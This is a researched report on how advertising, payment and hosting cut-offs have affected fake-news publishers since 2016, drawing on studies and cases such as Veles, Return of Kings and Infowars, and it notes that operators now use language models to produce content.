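# Cutting off advertising, payments and hosting: what past exclusions of fake-news sites predict for AI-enabled disinformation

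## How disinformation sites earn money and stay online

Websites that publish false news depend on the same commercial services as other news sites. Advertisers pay to reach their readers, payment companies process their donations and sales, and hosting companies keep their pages online. Since 2016, some of these companies have at times refused to serve publishers of false or hateful material. Such a refusal is a cut-off, and a cut-off that removes income is a demonetisation. Cut-offs appeal partly because a company that chooses its customers faces fewer legal obstacles than a government that bans speech. *Market Forces* (Bozarth and Budak, 2021) takes this point from earlier legal scholarship. But a cut-off does lasting harm only to publishers who cannot replace the lost service, and demonetisation matters most to those who need the money.

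Researchers in this field count a site as a "misinformation site" if a named list or rater classes it as regularly publishing false or misleading claims. The lists treat satire, partisan comment and poor journalism differently, so figures based on different lists are not exactly comparable.

### The sale of one page view

When a reader follows a Facebook link to a fake-news site, the page loads code from one or more ad servers, programs that each manage some of its ad spaces. As Bozarth and Budak describe the process, each ad server offers its spaces on an ad exchange, an automated market that auctions publishers' ad space as each page loads. Many publishers add a "header bidding" script, which requests bids from several exchanges at once so that they compete on price. Advertisers' software then bids, often using cookies or device identifiers to target particular kinds of reader, and the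 highest bidder's ad appears. Advertisers can exclude broad categories such as pornography, and some block particular sites or buy only from an approved list, but an ad can still appear on a page that nobody at the advertiser has seen.

A small publisher usually takes the simpler route of joining an ad network, a company that places advertisers' ads on many publishers' sites and pays the publishers a share of the revenue. Google's AdSense is the best known. Shortly after the 2016 US election, an advertising analyst explained in Digiday's *Google still fuels fake-news websites through its complex web* that Google could block a site from AdSense much more easily than from its exchange, AdX, because AdSense draws its advertisers from inside Google, while AdX brings together buyers and sellers whom Google often does not oversee. Sites can also sell ad space through resellers. *Who Funds Misinformation?*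 (2022) found that the best-known ad companies dealt directly with more than 40% of the fake-news sites in its sample, and through resellers with more than 60%. Public files named ads.txt and sellers.json should show who may sell a site's ad space, but sites can hide in "dark pools" by sharing one seller account with unrelated publishers.

Most of the advertiser's money reaches the publisher. In Google's own breakdown, its buying tool keeps about 15 cents of an advertiser's dollar on average, and AdSense passes on 80% of the rest, which leaves the publisher with 68 cents (Taylor, 2023, *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*). The split is similar on Google's exchange, which charged 20% of each sale, according to excerpts from an April 2025 court ruling in Tech Policy Press. In the third quarter of 2025, sellers of web and mobile ad space received 73.2% of spending by the large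 companies that share their data with the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body (ANA, *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*).

The April 2025 ruling found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this chain, but in September 2026 the same court declined to break up the business. Google keeps both its exchange and its ad server for publishers, and for six years it must deal with rival exchanges on equal terms (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). Being refused by Google therefore still costs a publisher more than being refused by any other company, although the new rules should make it somewhat easier to sell ad space elsewhere.

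### What the views are worth

Outsiders have to estimate how much a publisher earns in advertising per thousand page views. The Global Disinformation Index, in *The Quarter Billion Dollar Question* (2019), assumed $0.70 and noted other figures from $0.01 to $2.80. A site with a million page views a month would earn $700 at the assumed rate and $2,800 at the highest. Bozarth and Budak used $2.40 to $2.80 per thousand ads displayed, so a page with four ads would bring in about four times as much per thousand views. In the ANA benchmark for late 2025, large and fairly careful advertisers paid $3.48 per thousand ads in open web and mobile auctions. That price includes the middlemen's share, and it probably overstates what a fake-news site can charge.

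Estimates of the advertising money involved vary widely. The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit that rates news sites for risk, estimated $235 million a year for some 20,000 sites. It inferred traffic from popularity rankings and scaled up from a sample of about 1,700 sites. Bozarth and Budak studied 545 fake and low-quality sites in late 2019 and estimated that the ten largest ad firms together took in about $1 million a month from them. They estimated that Google earned no more than $11,400 a month from the sites their list tagged as outright "fake". Most of the money came from the much larger group of partisan, conspiracy and clickbait sites. However, they collected their data after the first wave of exclusions, which may already have reduced the number of outright fake sites.

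Figures for individual sites suggest that a few earn most of the income. The Global Disinformation Index cites an ad-tracking firm's estimate that a fake version of ABC News made about $500,000 in six months. *The more outrageous, the better* (Gillin, 2017) reports that the two owners of LibertyWriters claimed up to $40,000 a month before the 2016 election, while Robert Shooltz, who owned a smaller site, made about $1,000. In Slovakia, the company behind the largest disinformation site had revenue of €430,906 in 2018 and the third-largest site had €133,196, according to Eurozine's *The business of disinformation*. The American figures are estimates or the owners' own claims, and owners have some reason to exaggerate.

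### Earning from ads and paying for them

Operators buy advertising as well as earning money from it, and summaries of the research often confuse the two. The Government of Canada's *Fake for profit* includes a June 2017 interview with a 24-year-old in Kosovo, identified as Burim, who did both. He spent €20,000 on Facebook ads to bring one Facebook page to just over 100,000 members, and paid €2,000 for another page that had 100,000 likes. The pages linked to about a dozen of his own websites, which earned him between €400 and several thousand euros a day, mostly through Google's AdSense.

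An advertising company can refuse to place ads on a fake-news site or refuse to sell ads to it. Gillin reported that Facebook closed its Audience Network, which places ads on other companies' sites and apps, to fake-news sites, and separately rejected ads that linked to stories its fact-checking partners had disputed. Losing the Audience Network reduces a site's income but not its readership. If the site is instead banned from buying ads, it gets fewer views but still earns the same amount per thousand views. A study of one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

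### How far misinformation sites depend on advertising

The largest study of how misinformation sites earn money is by Ahmad and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. They combined lists of sites from the Global Disinformation Index, earlier research and NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, and matched them with advertising records from 2019 to 2021. The combined data covered 5,485 websites, of which 1,276 were misinformation sites. Advertising supported 74.5% of the misinformation sites. Few had an obvious source of income from readers. Among US sites that NewsGuard rated, 2.7% of misinformation sites had a paywall, compared with 25.0% of the others.

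Ahmad and colleagues also showed that companies often fund these sites without knowing it. Among the hundred most active advertisers, about 80% of those that used automated ad platforms in a given week appeared on a misinformation site that week, compared with about 8% of those that did not. In their survey of executives and managers, only 20% thought their own company's ads had recently run on such sites. Of the companies that asked to have this checked and appeared in the data, about 81% had advertised there.

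Two smaller studies found similar proportions. Han, Kumar and Durumeric (2022), in *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites*, found ads on 62.7% of 440 misinformation and hate sites in 2021, nearly twice the rate for a random sample of popular sites. Bozarth and Budak found that 29.6% of fake-news sites carried no ads, but those sites had only 7.5% of the traffic. The *Nature* figure may be a little high because that study's sample left out sites for which the tracking service had no advertising data. All three studies count sites that carry ads but don't measure what share of a site's income the ads provide.

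Bozarth and Budak tried to estimate how much fake-news sites depend on reputable ad servers, which they defined as those free of malware warnings. At about half the sites, the ten most common of these servers supplied more than a third of the advertising. Bozarth and Budak reasoned that few industries have profit margins above 20%, so a site that lost a third of its advertising would become unprofitable. This reasoning only works if the vacated ad space stays empty, but Han and colleagues counted an average of seven ad providers per site, and the others could fill the gap, perhaps at a lower price. The 20% figure also comes from ordinary businesses. Burim's seven employees copied all their articles from other websites, so his margin may have been far higher.

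### Payments, addresses and hosting

Sites that cannot earn enough from advertising ask for donations or sell things. A reader who donates by card sends the card details to a payment processor such as PayPal or Stripe. The processor sends the request through a card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the reader's bank, which approves it, and the money goes to the site's bank. Han and colleagues found PayPal on 43 of the 440 sites they studied, compared with 67 of 10,000 ordinary sites, and 40 of the 43 used it for donations. Six of the 43 also asked for Bitcoin, which needs no processor, and four used Patreon, a service for regular payments to creators.

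To stay online, a site needs a domain registrar to register its address and a host to store its pages. Most larger sites also use a delivery network, which serves copies of the pages from machines near the reader. Controversial sites also need protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic until it fails. Cloudflare offers delivery and basic protection for free, and Han and colleagues found that 34.3% of the misinformation sites and 19.6% of the ordinary ones used it. At least 23 of the 151 misinformation sites using Cloudflare had publicly reported such attacks.

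| Service | Can it refuse a customer? | Can the site replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ad network | Yes, under its rules for publishers | Usually, though perhaps with a worse-paying firm |
| Ad exchange | Yes, but resellers can let the site back in | Usually |
| Payment processor | Yes | Sometimes; cryptocurrency remains, with fewer donors |
| Card network or bank | Yes, within banking law | Hardly, for card payments: every processor needs them |
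| Domain registrar | Yes | Easily: the 440 sites used 47 of them |
| Host | Yes | Easily, at a higher price for notorious sites |
| Attack protection | Yes | With more trouble: few free alternatives exist |

All of these companies can generally drop a customer under the terms of a contract without proving that any article was false, but few had written rules against misinformation. Han and colleagues read the terms of the main hosts and found that most barred incitement to violence, but none of those they describe barred misinformation as such. Of the registrars they checked, only Tucows did. They also found that sites that lost a host or registrar nearly always returned through another, though these sites were few and mostly prominent hate sites with loyal supporters. One alternative protection service cost $159 a month, which a small site might not be able to afford.

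### Who runs the sites

Commercial operators publish false content to make money. The teenagers behind many of the 2016 election sites were in this group. *The Disinformation Economy* (Carter Center, 2024) describes them as people who knew how to turn clicks into advertising revenue and had no political cause. Burim told his interviewer that he did not read the stories. If false content stops making money, such operators have good reason to quit or switch to other content, such as recipes.

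Other operators believe what they publish but still need money to run their sites. All News Pipeline, a conspiracy-theory site that Han and colleagues quote, complained in 2018 that advertising no longer covered the costs of small independent sites. Demonetisation can shrink a publisher like this, or push it to ask its readers for money, without changing its purpose. Shooltz, whose site fell between satire and fake news, was closer to a hobbyist. He told Gillin that without ads he would keep writing but spend less on promotion.

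A sponsored operator can run at a loss because a state, party or client pays its costs, but it may still carry ads. In June 2019, the Global Disinformation Index documented an Audi ad on the English-language site of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Losing that income would hardly have affected RT, whereas losing a host or domain can interrupt any operator. Sponsored operators are also hard to distinguish from those that depend on ads, because both can run pages full of them.

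### Judging whether a cut-off worked

Four outcomes matter in each case. *Income* is what the operator earns from all sources, including donations, after the cut-off. Outsiders seldom see it and usually have to rely on the operator's own complaints. *Traffic* is the number of visits, which analytics firms estimate with large errors for small sites. *Output* is how much the operator publishes. *Re-emergence* is the return of the site through another provider, or of its operator under another name. Researchers easily miss an operator who returns under another name. Burim routinely changed his sites' addresses to avoid detection, so the disappearance of one site would have been little evidence of how his business was doing. The outcomes can also diverge, since a site may lose most of its income and still publish as much as before.

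A fall in a site's income after a cut-off doesn't prove that the cut-off caused it, because other things, such as advertising prices, also affect income. Fiducia, which works with the ANA on its benchmark, reported that the average price of a thousand ads fell by a fifth, from $5.55 in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.42 in the first quarter of 2026, though a change in the companies taking part may explain some of the drop. A publisher that lost an ad network that winter would have lost income for both reasons.

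Difference-in-differences is a method for separating a measure's effect from other changes that happen at the same time. It compares the change in a group affected by the measure with the change in a similar, unaffected group over the same period. If monthly income falls from $1,000 to $500 at sites that lost an ad network, and from $1,000 to $800 at comparable sites that kept it, the estimated effect is a loss of $500 minus $200, or $300. The estimate is valid only if income would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the cut-off. It would be wrong if, for example, Facebook also demoted the cut-off sites in its news feed that month. When a provider drops a single well-known publisher, there may be no comparable group.

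## Google and Facebook exclude fake-news sites from advertising, 2016 to 2018

The first large exclusions followed the US presidential election of November 2016. Because they applied to many sites at once, researchers could attempt before-and-after comparisons, which are rarely possible when a provider drops one publisher. One such study found that the sharing of false stories on Facebook fell by 75% relative to Twitter after a ban on buying ads, but it did not measure any loss of income.

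### What the companies changed

Google and Facebook both announced new rules on 14 November 2016, six days after the US presidential election. Google's rule applied to AdSense, its network for smaller publishers, which would no longer place ads on pages that misstated or concealed who the publisher was, what it published or what the site was for, according to a statement quoted in *Facebook, Google take aim at fake news by blocking ad revenue* (Holmes, 2016).

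A site that posed as a New York newsroom but operated from Europe broke Google's rule, but publishing a false story, such as the invented "Pizzagate" scandal about the Clintons, was not enough to break it. Many people took the rule for a ban on false stories, partly because one of Google's own examples of a violation was a site "deceptively presenting fake news articles as real". Google quietly deleted that example around the new year, then confirmed to the trade press that it had never meant to judge whether articles were true, as MarTech's *Google isn’t actually tackling ‘fake news’ content on its ad network* reported.

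Facebook barred fake-news publishers from earning money through its Audience Network. The network already excluded misleading and deceptive content. Facebook added the words "fake news" to a list of banned material that included pornography and gambling, according to Quartz's *Facebook is banning fake news publishers from its ad network*. A spokesperson told Holmes that the old policy had "implied" this ban, so the announcement may have changed little in practice. It also did not apply to the news feed, as Fortune (2016) pointed out, and users could go on sharing the same stories.

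The ban on buying ads came a month later. On 15 December, Mosseri (2016), who ran Facebook's news feed, announced in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* that stories flagged as fake by outside fact-checkers could not be turned into Facebook ads. He also introduced warning labels for flagged stories and said that the stories might appear lower in the feed. In August 2017 Facebook extended the ban to all advertising by pages that repeatedly shared such stories. Shukla and Lyons (2017) explained in *Blocking Ads From Pages that Repeatedly Share False News* that some pages had bought ads to build an audience for false news.

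### How many publishers Google removed

The only official count is in Google's *How we fought bad ads, sites and scammers in 2016*. In November and December 2016, Google reviewed 550 sites it suspected of misrepresenting themselves, for instance by impersonating news organisations. It took action against 340 of them and permanently expelled nearly 200 publishers.

Nobody outside Google knows how many of these published fake news. The 340 sites had committed "other offenses" as well as misrepresentation, and Google did not separate the two. *Google Banned 200 Publishers From Its Ad Network* (Begley, 2017) reports that only some of the expelled publishers ran fake-news sites and that Google declined to release a list. AdSense had some two million publishers at the time, so Google expelled about one in 10,000. Google also suspended more than 1,300 accounts in 2016 for "tabloid cloaking", but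 these don't count as demonetised publishers because they belonged to advertisers whose ads imitated news headlines and led to shops selling weight-loss products.

Google softened its approach within months. *These three advertising networks are powering fake news*, from Media Matters, cites a May 2017 report by the technology site Recode that Google would mainly remove ads from individual pages instead of whole sites, a policy Recode called "more lenient". A publisher could lose the ads on one story and keep them on the others.

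### Veles before the cut-off

Veles is a former industrial town of about 50,000 people in what is now North Macedonia. For years, some residents had run websites about health food and cars for American readers. *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime and corruption, reports that the first resident to try American politics was Trajche Arsov, a lawyer who registered a site with his brother in September 2015. Others copied the idea, and by the 2016 US election the town had at least 100 pro-Trump sites.

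The best-described operator is an 18-year-old whom *The Macedonian Teens Who Mastered Fake News* (Subramanian, 2017) calls Boris. He copied articles from American websites and posted links to them in Facebook groups for Trump supporters, using about 200 fake profiles he had bought. Google's ads on his two political sites earned him nearly $16,000 between August and November 2016, while the average monthly salary in Macedonia was $371.

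Boris put his revenue at about $15 per thousand impressions, more than five times the highest rate the Global Disinformation Index mentions. He may have exaggerated, but he also broke up his articles with large ads. By his account, one visitor in five clicked on an ad as a result, and American readers were worth about three times as much as others. At $15 per thousand, earning $16,000 would have taken just over a million impressions.

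Other residents reported very different sums. A 20-year-old in Arab News' *How a Macedonian town became a ‘fake news’ epicenter* (2018) said he made about €200 a month. A teenager in BBC News' *The city getting rich from fake news* earned about €1,800 in the single month he worked. One of the more successful publishers told NBC News he had made at least $60,000 in six months, according to NBC Bay Area. *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, by Hughes and Waismel-Manor, describes interviews that Hughes carried out in Veles in May 2018. Three operators reported making about €1,000 extra a month, and locals said six residents had made more than $1 million in 2016.

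The highest figures are the least trustworthy. Hughes also heard a rumour that President Trump was paying one resident $500 a month out of gratitude, and Arsov later claimed that foreign television crews paid people in Veles to say what the crews wanted to hear. But even €200 a month was more than half a local salary, and everyone who described their motives to Hughes and Waismel-Manor talked about money.

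### What the cut-offs did in Veles

Google removed the ads from Boris's sites on 24 November 2016, ten days after announcing its rule, and he abandoned the sites. He still had an audience, since a link to his last post drew 292 shares in one Facebook group alone. Demonetisation worked as its supporters hope on Boris, who published only for money. But he told Subramanian that he wanted to build more websites, probably on subjects other than politics.

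Some operators may also have lost money they had already earned. Mirko Ceselkoski, who taught many of them how to run such sites, said that former students had called him in a panic because Google had withdrawn its ads without paying them in full. One believed that Google owed him more than $60,000. But Arsov said in Truthmeter.mk's *From Veles with clicks*, a 2025 article by local journalists, that Google had paid everyone what they had earned. The difference matters because an operator who loses several months' earnings may have no money left to start again.

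Google's enforcement was slow or patchy. Later in 2017, three Veles producers told CNN that Google had suspended their ad accounts "in recent months", so they had presumably kept or regained Google's ads for much of the year after the rule took effect. Facebook had also blocked their pages. Producers got around the blocks by buying children's Facebook accounts for €2 each and giving them American-sounding names. Google would not tell CNN how many Macedonian accounts it had closed.

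The larger publishers seem to have suffered more from losing their Facebook pages. In May and June 2017 Facebook took down more than 30 pages run from Macedonia, according to BuzzFeed News' *Macedonian Publishers Are Panicking After Facebook Killed Their US Political Pages*. One publisher lost a page with 1.3 million fans. Another estimated he had spent about $100,000 over the years on Facebook ads for his four pages. Facebook said it was removing spam and was not singling out Macedonians. Several publishers also lost pages about horses, motorcycles and muscle cars. American rivals had spent months reporting the Macedonians for stealing their articles, which may have contributed to the removals.

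The owners of LibertyWriters, the high-earning American site, worked with Arsov during 2016. Their Facebook page, which had 1.8 million fans, was gone by November 2017. Arsov's own pages, which had more than 2 million followers, stayed up until April 2018, when Facebook removed them all on one day. He told OCCRP that a publisher who loses his page "cannot work anymore".

In the 2025 interview, Arsov said that the Veles political sites kept publishing at the same pace through 2017 and stopped only in 2018. OCCRP reported that Google expelled the sites from AdSense before Facebook began removing their pages. If both accounts are right, some publishers continued for months without AdSense, presumably with ads from other networks. The evidence comes from a few interviews with people who had reasons not to be fully truthful, but it suggests that losing Google's ads made a teenager with two copied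 websites quit, while a business with employees and 2 million followers kept going.

A second Macedonian network shows a similar pattern. In January 2019 Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, and its Dutch partner Nieuwscheckers described more than 70 fake-news sites run by people in Kumanovo, another town near the capital. The average number of likes, shares and comments per article had dropped sharply from April 2018, which Lead Stories attributed to Facebook's measures. The operators responded by registering new addresses more often, up from about one a month to five or six in some months. When Lead Stories asked about AdSense, a Google spokesperson said the company's systems sometimes overlook sites that break the rules. The operators closed dozens of the sites soon after the investigation appeared.

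### The same operators by 2025

Most of the Veles operators had given up American politics by 2025 because it no longer paid, according to Truthmeter.mk. By 2021, the address of Arsov's first site led to a page about online gambling. Others sold "Trump cards", souvenir debit cards that buyers hoped would become valuable if Trump returned to office. In 2024, Radio Free Europe found 69 sellers' profiles on the messaging service Telegram, 45 of them in Veles.

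Political pages were still running in 2024, however. That year Forbes found 67 Facebook pages that posed as the work of American patriots. They had more than nine million followers between them, and Forbes traced 33 of them to North Macedonia. AI had produced much of the pages' content. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed the pages after Forbes asked about them.

In *From Macedonia With Facts*, Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, reports on a visit to both towns in November 2025. Schenk concluded that ad-filled blogs of copied articles were finished, partly because links no longer spread as easily on Facebook. The operators had moved into online scams, cryptocurrency, dropshipping (selling goods that a supplier ships to the buyer) and mass-produced AI content. Ceselkoski told Truthmeter.mk that he and his colleagues now use AI to write texts and speed up marketing campaigns.

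Language models also solve two problems that these operators had in 2016. Boris's English was too poor to write articles, so he copied them, which gave rivals grounds for complaint. Arsov avoided this by hiring American writers, who took a significant part of the earnings. Schenk notes that a language model produces fluent English that does not trigger complaints about plagiarism. Operators can now get original text without paying writers. Schenk's account of what the operators do is second-hand, from local fact-checkers.

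### Did a ban on buying ads reduce sharing?

Chiou and Tucker (2018) tried to measure the effect of Facebook's ban on advertising fake news by studying false stories about childhood vaccines (*Fake News and Advertising on Social Media*). Facebook had acted because of political stories, so the timing of the ban should have been unrelated to vaccines.

In January 2017 they searched for 26 terms, such as "measles" and "whooping cough", on Hoaxy, a search engine built at Indiana University. Hoaxy tracks articles from sites that news and fact-checking organisations have listed as unreliable or satirical, and it gave the total number of Facebook shares and tweets for each article. The sample had 354 observations, in 177 pairs of one for Facebook and one for Twitter.

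Twitter, which had not changed its advertising policy, served as the control group. Chiou and Tucker used a form of difference-in-differences that compares proportions:

(Facebook shares after the ban ÷ Facebook shares before) ÷ (Twitter shares after ÷ Twitter shares before)

Suppose that shares of a typical article fell from 1,000 to 200 on Facebook and from 100 to 80 on Twitter. Facebook shares would be at 0.2 of their earlier level and Twitter shares at 0.8, and the ratio of the two, 0.25, is a relative fall of 75%. The study's estimate of this ratio comes from a regression on the logarithm of shares, with controls for the article's age, its month of publication and the search term. The coefficient was −1.415, and e to the power of −1.415 is about 0.24, which gives the reported fall of about 75%. The standard error of 0.461 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 40% to 90%.

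Several checks support the result. Chiou and Tucker got the same estimate when they compared each article's shares on Facebook with its shares on Twitter. They found no sign that Facebook shares were already falling relative to Twitter shares in the four months before the ban. The fall was larger for vaccines given in early childhood, about which they expected more false stories. A comparison with 14 children's health topics, such as ear infections, where they expected fewer false stories, gives weaker support. The estimated fall for those topics was not statistically significant, but it was still about 45%, and the samples are too small to show that it differs from the fall for vaccines.

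A more serious problem is that the ban may not have begun in mid-November 2016, as Chiou and Tucker say it did. Facebook's statements at that time were about sites earning money through the Audience Network. Mosseri announced the ban on promoting flagged stories on 15 December, along with the labels and the lower ranking. Facebook already had rules against misleading ads and may have enforced them more strictly from November, but Chiou and Tucker had no data on which articles anyone had paid to promote. The articles could have lost shares because the ads stopped, because Facebook showed the stories to fewer people, or both.

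The sample is also small, and the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the text, nearly 20% of the articles appeared after the ban, but the summary table gives 64%. The text is probably right, because the check on the four months before the ban uses 286 of the 354 observations, which leaves at most 68, or 19%, for the period afterwards. In that case the 75% figure depends on about 34 articles. The summary table also gives the youngest article an age of 341 days, although anything published after the ban was at most two months old when Chiou and Tucker ran their searches. These may be clerical errors that do not affect the estimate, but a reader cannot tell without the data.

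The 75% figure, even if correct, measures shares, not visits or income. Chiou and Tucker found that Facebook supplied 13.3% of the traffic to the sites in their sample. If visits from Facebook fell as much as shares did, a typical site would have lost about a tenth of its traffic and advertising income. Operators like those in Veles, who found their readers mainly through Facebook, would have lost far more.

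### Three years of Facebook and Twitter data

Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (2018), in *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, used a much larger sample of 570 fake-news sites, compiled by combining five lists from fact-checkers, journalists and researchers. They counted how often Facebook and Twitter users interacted with the sites' articles each month from January 2015 to July 2018. The lists were broad, and the largest sites on them included the Daily Caller, Britain's Daily Express and the Babylon Bee, which publishes satire.

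Facebook engagements (shares, comments and reactions such as likes) with fake-news sites fell from about 200 million a month at the end of 2016 to about 70 million in mid-2018, while Twitter shares of the sites' articles continued to rise. The ratio of Facebook engagements to Twitter shares dropped from about 45 to 1 around the election to about 15 to 1, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu put the overall fall at roughly 60%. The ratio stayed fairly stable for major news sites, small news sites, and business and culture sites, so something seems to have reduced the spread of fake-news sites in particular on Facebook.

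The advertising rules were only one of many possible causes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu list twelve announcements that Facebook made about false news between December 2016 and June 2018. In January 2018 alone, it began to favour posts from friends and family, news from sources that users rated as trustworthy, and local news. Any of these changes could have reduced engagement with fake-news sites without the advertising rules. For sites that one of the lists placed in its two less extreme categories, the timing also fits poorly, because the ratio fell mainly during 2016, before most of the announcements. Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu call their evidence "far from definitive".

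The comparison is even less informative about Google's rule. If a site loses AdSense and so publishes less, its engagement should fall on both Facebook and Twitter, and the ratio between them need not change. The Twitter figures are more useful, and they show little sign that demonetisation shrank the group as a whole. Users continued to share these sites' articles on Twitter 4 to 6 million times a month after the end of 2016. Demonetisation could still have closed many small sites without much effect on the total, since a few large sites account for much of it.

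### Where fake-news sites still found ads

Many sites never lost Google's ads. MarTech found hundreds of highly partisan sites, including Breitbart, still in Google's display network in 2017. Publishers that Google rejected could turn to less demanding ad networks. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the American media, named Revcontent and Content.ad among the networks that still served fake-news sites that year. Revcontent had said it did not want "to be in a censorship role", and later said it struggled to keep up because publishers could change their content at any time.

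In late 2019, three years after its rule, Google still supplied 48% of the ad traffic on fake-news sites and 32% on low-quality ones, according to Bozarth and Budak's data, reported by Hendrix (2021) in *Researchers find Google serves nearly half of all ad traffic*. Bozarth and Budak found that the ten largest reputable ad servers together supplied 66.7% of the ad traffic on fake-news sites and 55.6% on low-quality sites, so a few companies acting together could have removed most of the advertising. But only 6.7% of the fake-news sites got all their ads from those ten servers, according to BOOM's *Google Serves Half Of Ad Traffic For Fake News Websites, Finds Study*. The other sites that carried ads already had at least one more supplier, often one that security tools had linked to malware.

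Many fake-news sites had nonetheless closed by then. Bozarth and Budak started from a 2018 list of 765 misleading sites by the media scholar Melissa Zimdars and found 545 still active. Of the sites on a separate PolitiFact list, 60% were defunct. Demonetisation could have caused these closures, but small websites often close for other reasons, and the Kumanovo operators were opening several new addresses a month while older ones lost readers.

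## Single publishers cut off by ad networks and payment processors

Shares and likes give little idea of how much money a publisher loses when its ads or payments stop, but sometimes a founder complains publicly about lost income or a lawsuit forces a company to disclose its finances. The results in these cases vary widely. Return of Kings, a misogynist site, stopped publishing after losing more than four-fifths of its income, while Infowars, a conspiracy-theory site that sells its own goods, took in more money after its cut-offs than before.

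### Do sites struggle more without income than without a host?

Han and colleagues concluded that misinformation sites struggle more after losing their income than after losing a host. They took OpenSources, a 2017 list of 826 misleading sites, and removed 314 defunct sites and 72 satirical ones. In August and September 2021, their program opened several pages from each of the remaining 440 sites in Chrome and recorded which companies' servers the pages contacted. They counted a company as an ad provider if its servers delivered an image larger than a single pixel, since single-pixel images usually track visitors. They identified hosts by the network that delivered the page, and registrars from public records.

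The average of seven ad providers per site is probably a little too high, because this method also counted Facebook's "Like" button as an ad. Google's DoubleClick served 34.4% of the misinformation sites that carried ads. Revcontent served 22.8% of them, compared with 0.2% of ordinary sites with ads.

This survey is good evidence about which companies serve the sites, but it covers only one point in time, so it could not measure what happens when a provider leaves. For that, Han and colleagues relied on a few cases, mostly hate sites, and they call this evidence anecdotal. Only one of the sites they describe, Return of Kings, stopped publishing. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, lost advertising, PayPal and card payments but kept going on cryptocurrency donations. It is a counterexample to their suggestion that a site may give up if it loses both ads and payments.

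The 314 dead sites might have provided a better test, since some may have closed because they lost their ads. But Han and colleagues needed working pages to study and did not investigate why the dead sites had closed.

### Return of Kings

Daryush Valizadeh, known as Roosh V, wrote seduction guides and founded the website Return of Kings in 2012. PayPal froze his account in 2017, according to The Daily Beast's *Major ‘Men’s Rights’ Site Shuts Down After Paypal, Amazon Bans*. Ad networks then refused to serve the site, Disqus removed its comments section, and in September 2018 Amazon stopped selling several of his books. On 1 October 2018 he announced an "indefinite hiatus". In a statement quoted in Vice's *Roosh V Shuttering His Godawful Misogynist Website After Successful Boycotts*, he wrote that the site had half the traffic and less than one-fifth of the income it had at its peak.

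If traffic and income peaked at about the same time, each visit now earned less than 40% of what it once had, as would be expected after the loss of ads and PayPal. Valizadeh also blamed the bans for the loss of readers. He had laid off the site's editor in 2017 and cut contributors' pay, and he wrote that the articles then got worse and that this further reduced traffic and income. This is a plausible account of how demonetisation can reduce output, but nobody else has seen the figures, and Valizadeh had reason to blame the companies that had banned him.

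He had other reasons to stop. He said in the same announcement that he was burnt out, and he could still reach followers and earn money without running a site that needed an editor and paid writers. He still had accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, as Vice's *After PayPal Ban, Men’s Rights Activist Roosh V Shuts Down His Site* noted, and six weeks later his new book ranked 22nd on Barnes & Noble's bestseller list, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremists.

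Han and colleagues found no new articles on Return of Kings after October 2018, although its pages were still online and showed ads from MGID, a less selective network. Valizadeh later announced that he had found God, according to The Daily Beast. This may help explain why he never revived the site, which was about seducing women. The cut-offs probably hastened the site's end, but it might have survived them if its owner had been less weary.

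### Losing Google's ads alone

American Free Press lost Google's ads in 2017 because of anti-Semitic content, and Google was still refusing to serve it when Han and colleagues examined it four years later. By then it had built most of its ads directly into its own pages, and Google cannot remove ads that a publisher sells and places itself. The site also used header bidding to reach other buyers. It stayed in business, but nobody has published its income before or after the ban, so we don't know how much of the lost money the direct sales replaced.

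ZeroHedge, a financial site known for sensational headlines and conspiracy theories, got Google's ads back by deleting comments that broke Google's rules and moderating new ones. Google holds publishers responsible for what readers post, and removes ads from a whole site if violations are widespread. In June 2020 it found that ZeroHedge's comments repeatedly broke its rule against "dangerous and derogatory" content, according to Fox Business' *Google blocks ZeroHedge from ad platform, warns The Federalist over comment sections*.

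Han and colleagues date Google's ad ban on ZeroHedge to June 2019 and report that it lasted a month. News coverage from the time places it in June 2020. Business Insider's *Google has started allowing right-wing financial site ZeroHedge to make money* (2020) cites a Google spokesperson who said that ads resumed on 21 June, about a week after the ban. The public learned of this only on 14 July, which probably explains why Han and colleagues report a month. A week without Google's ads is too short to show much about how far ZeroHedge depended on them. The threat was enough to make ZeroHedge police its readers, but Google had not asked it to change its articles.

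Google gave The Federalist, a conservative magazine, three days to deal with its comments and dropped the matter once the comments section was gone, according to the Free Speech Project's *Google Ads reprimands publications for racist content in wake of Floyd protests*. NBC News had initially reported that Google had also banned the magazine, so a list of cut-offs compiled from that week's headlines would wrongly include The Federalist.

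Twitter banned ZeroHedge in January 2020 over an article that named a Chinese scientist and accused him, without evidence, of creating the coronavirus. Business Insider reported that Twitter restored the account in June and admitted that the ban had been a mistake. ZeroHedge went more than four months without a Twitter account, but its website stayed online throughout.

### Infowars and its store

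Alex Jones's Infowars is the best-documented case because the parents of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued him for calling the massacre a hoax, and the lawsuits exposed his finances. Facebook, YouTube and other platforms removed Jones in August 2018. PayPal ended its contract with Infowars in September (Vanian, 2018, *PayPal Terminates Its Contract with Alex Jones Conspiracy Site Infowars*).

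Infowars earned far more from its store than from ads. In 2022 its parent company, Free Speech Systems, told a bankruptcy court that about 80% of its revenue came from selling products, mainly dietary supplements, and 11% from advertising, according to Law&Crime's *Citing Millions in Liabilities, Company Owned by Alex Jones Files for Bankruptcy*. If every ad network had cut off Infowars, it would have lost at most about a ninth of its revenue.

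PayPal seemed much harder to replace. In August 2018 more than 60% of visitors to the Infowars store went on to PayPal's site, according to *As Alex Jones rails against ‘Big Tech,’ his Infowars stores still thrive*, a news report reposted by the Center for Environmental Health. But the store kept selling after PayPal left. Its managers texted Jones daily sales totals, and the messages became public during the lawsuits. On one Tuesday in August 2019, nearly a year after PayPal's exit, the store took $137,342, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *‘Absolutely Bonkers’* (2023).

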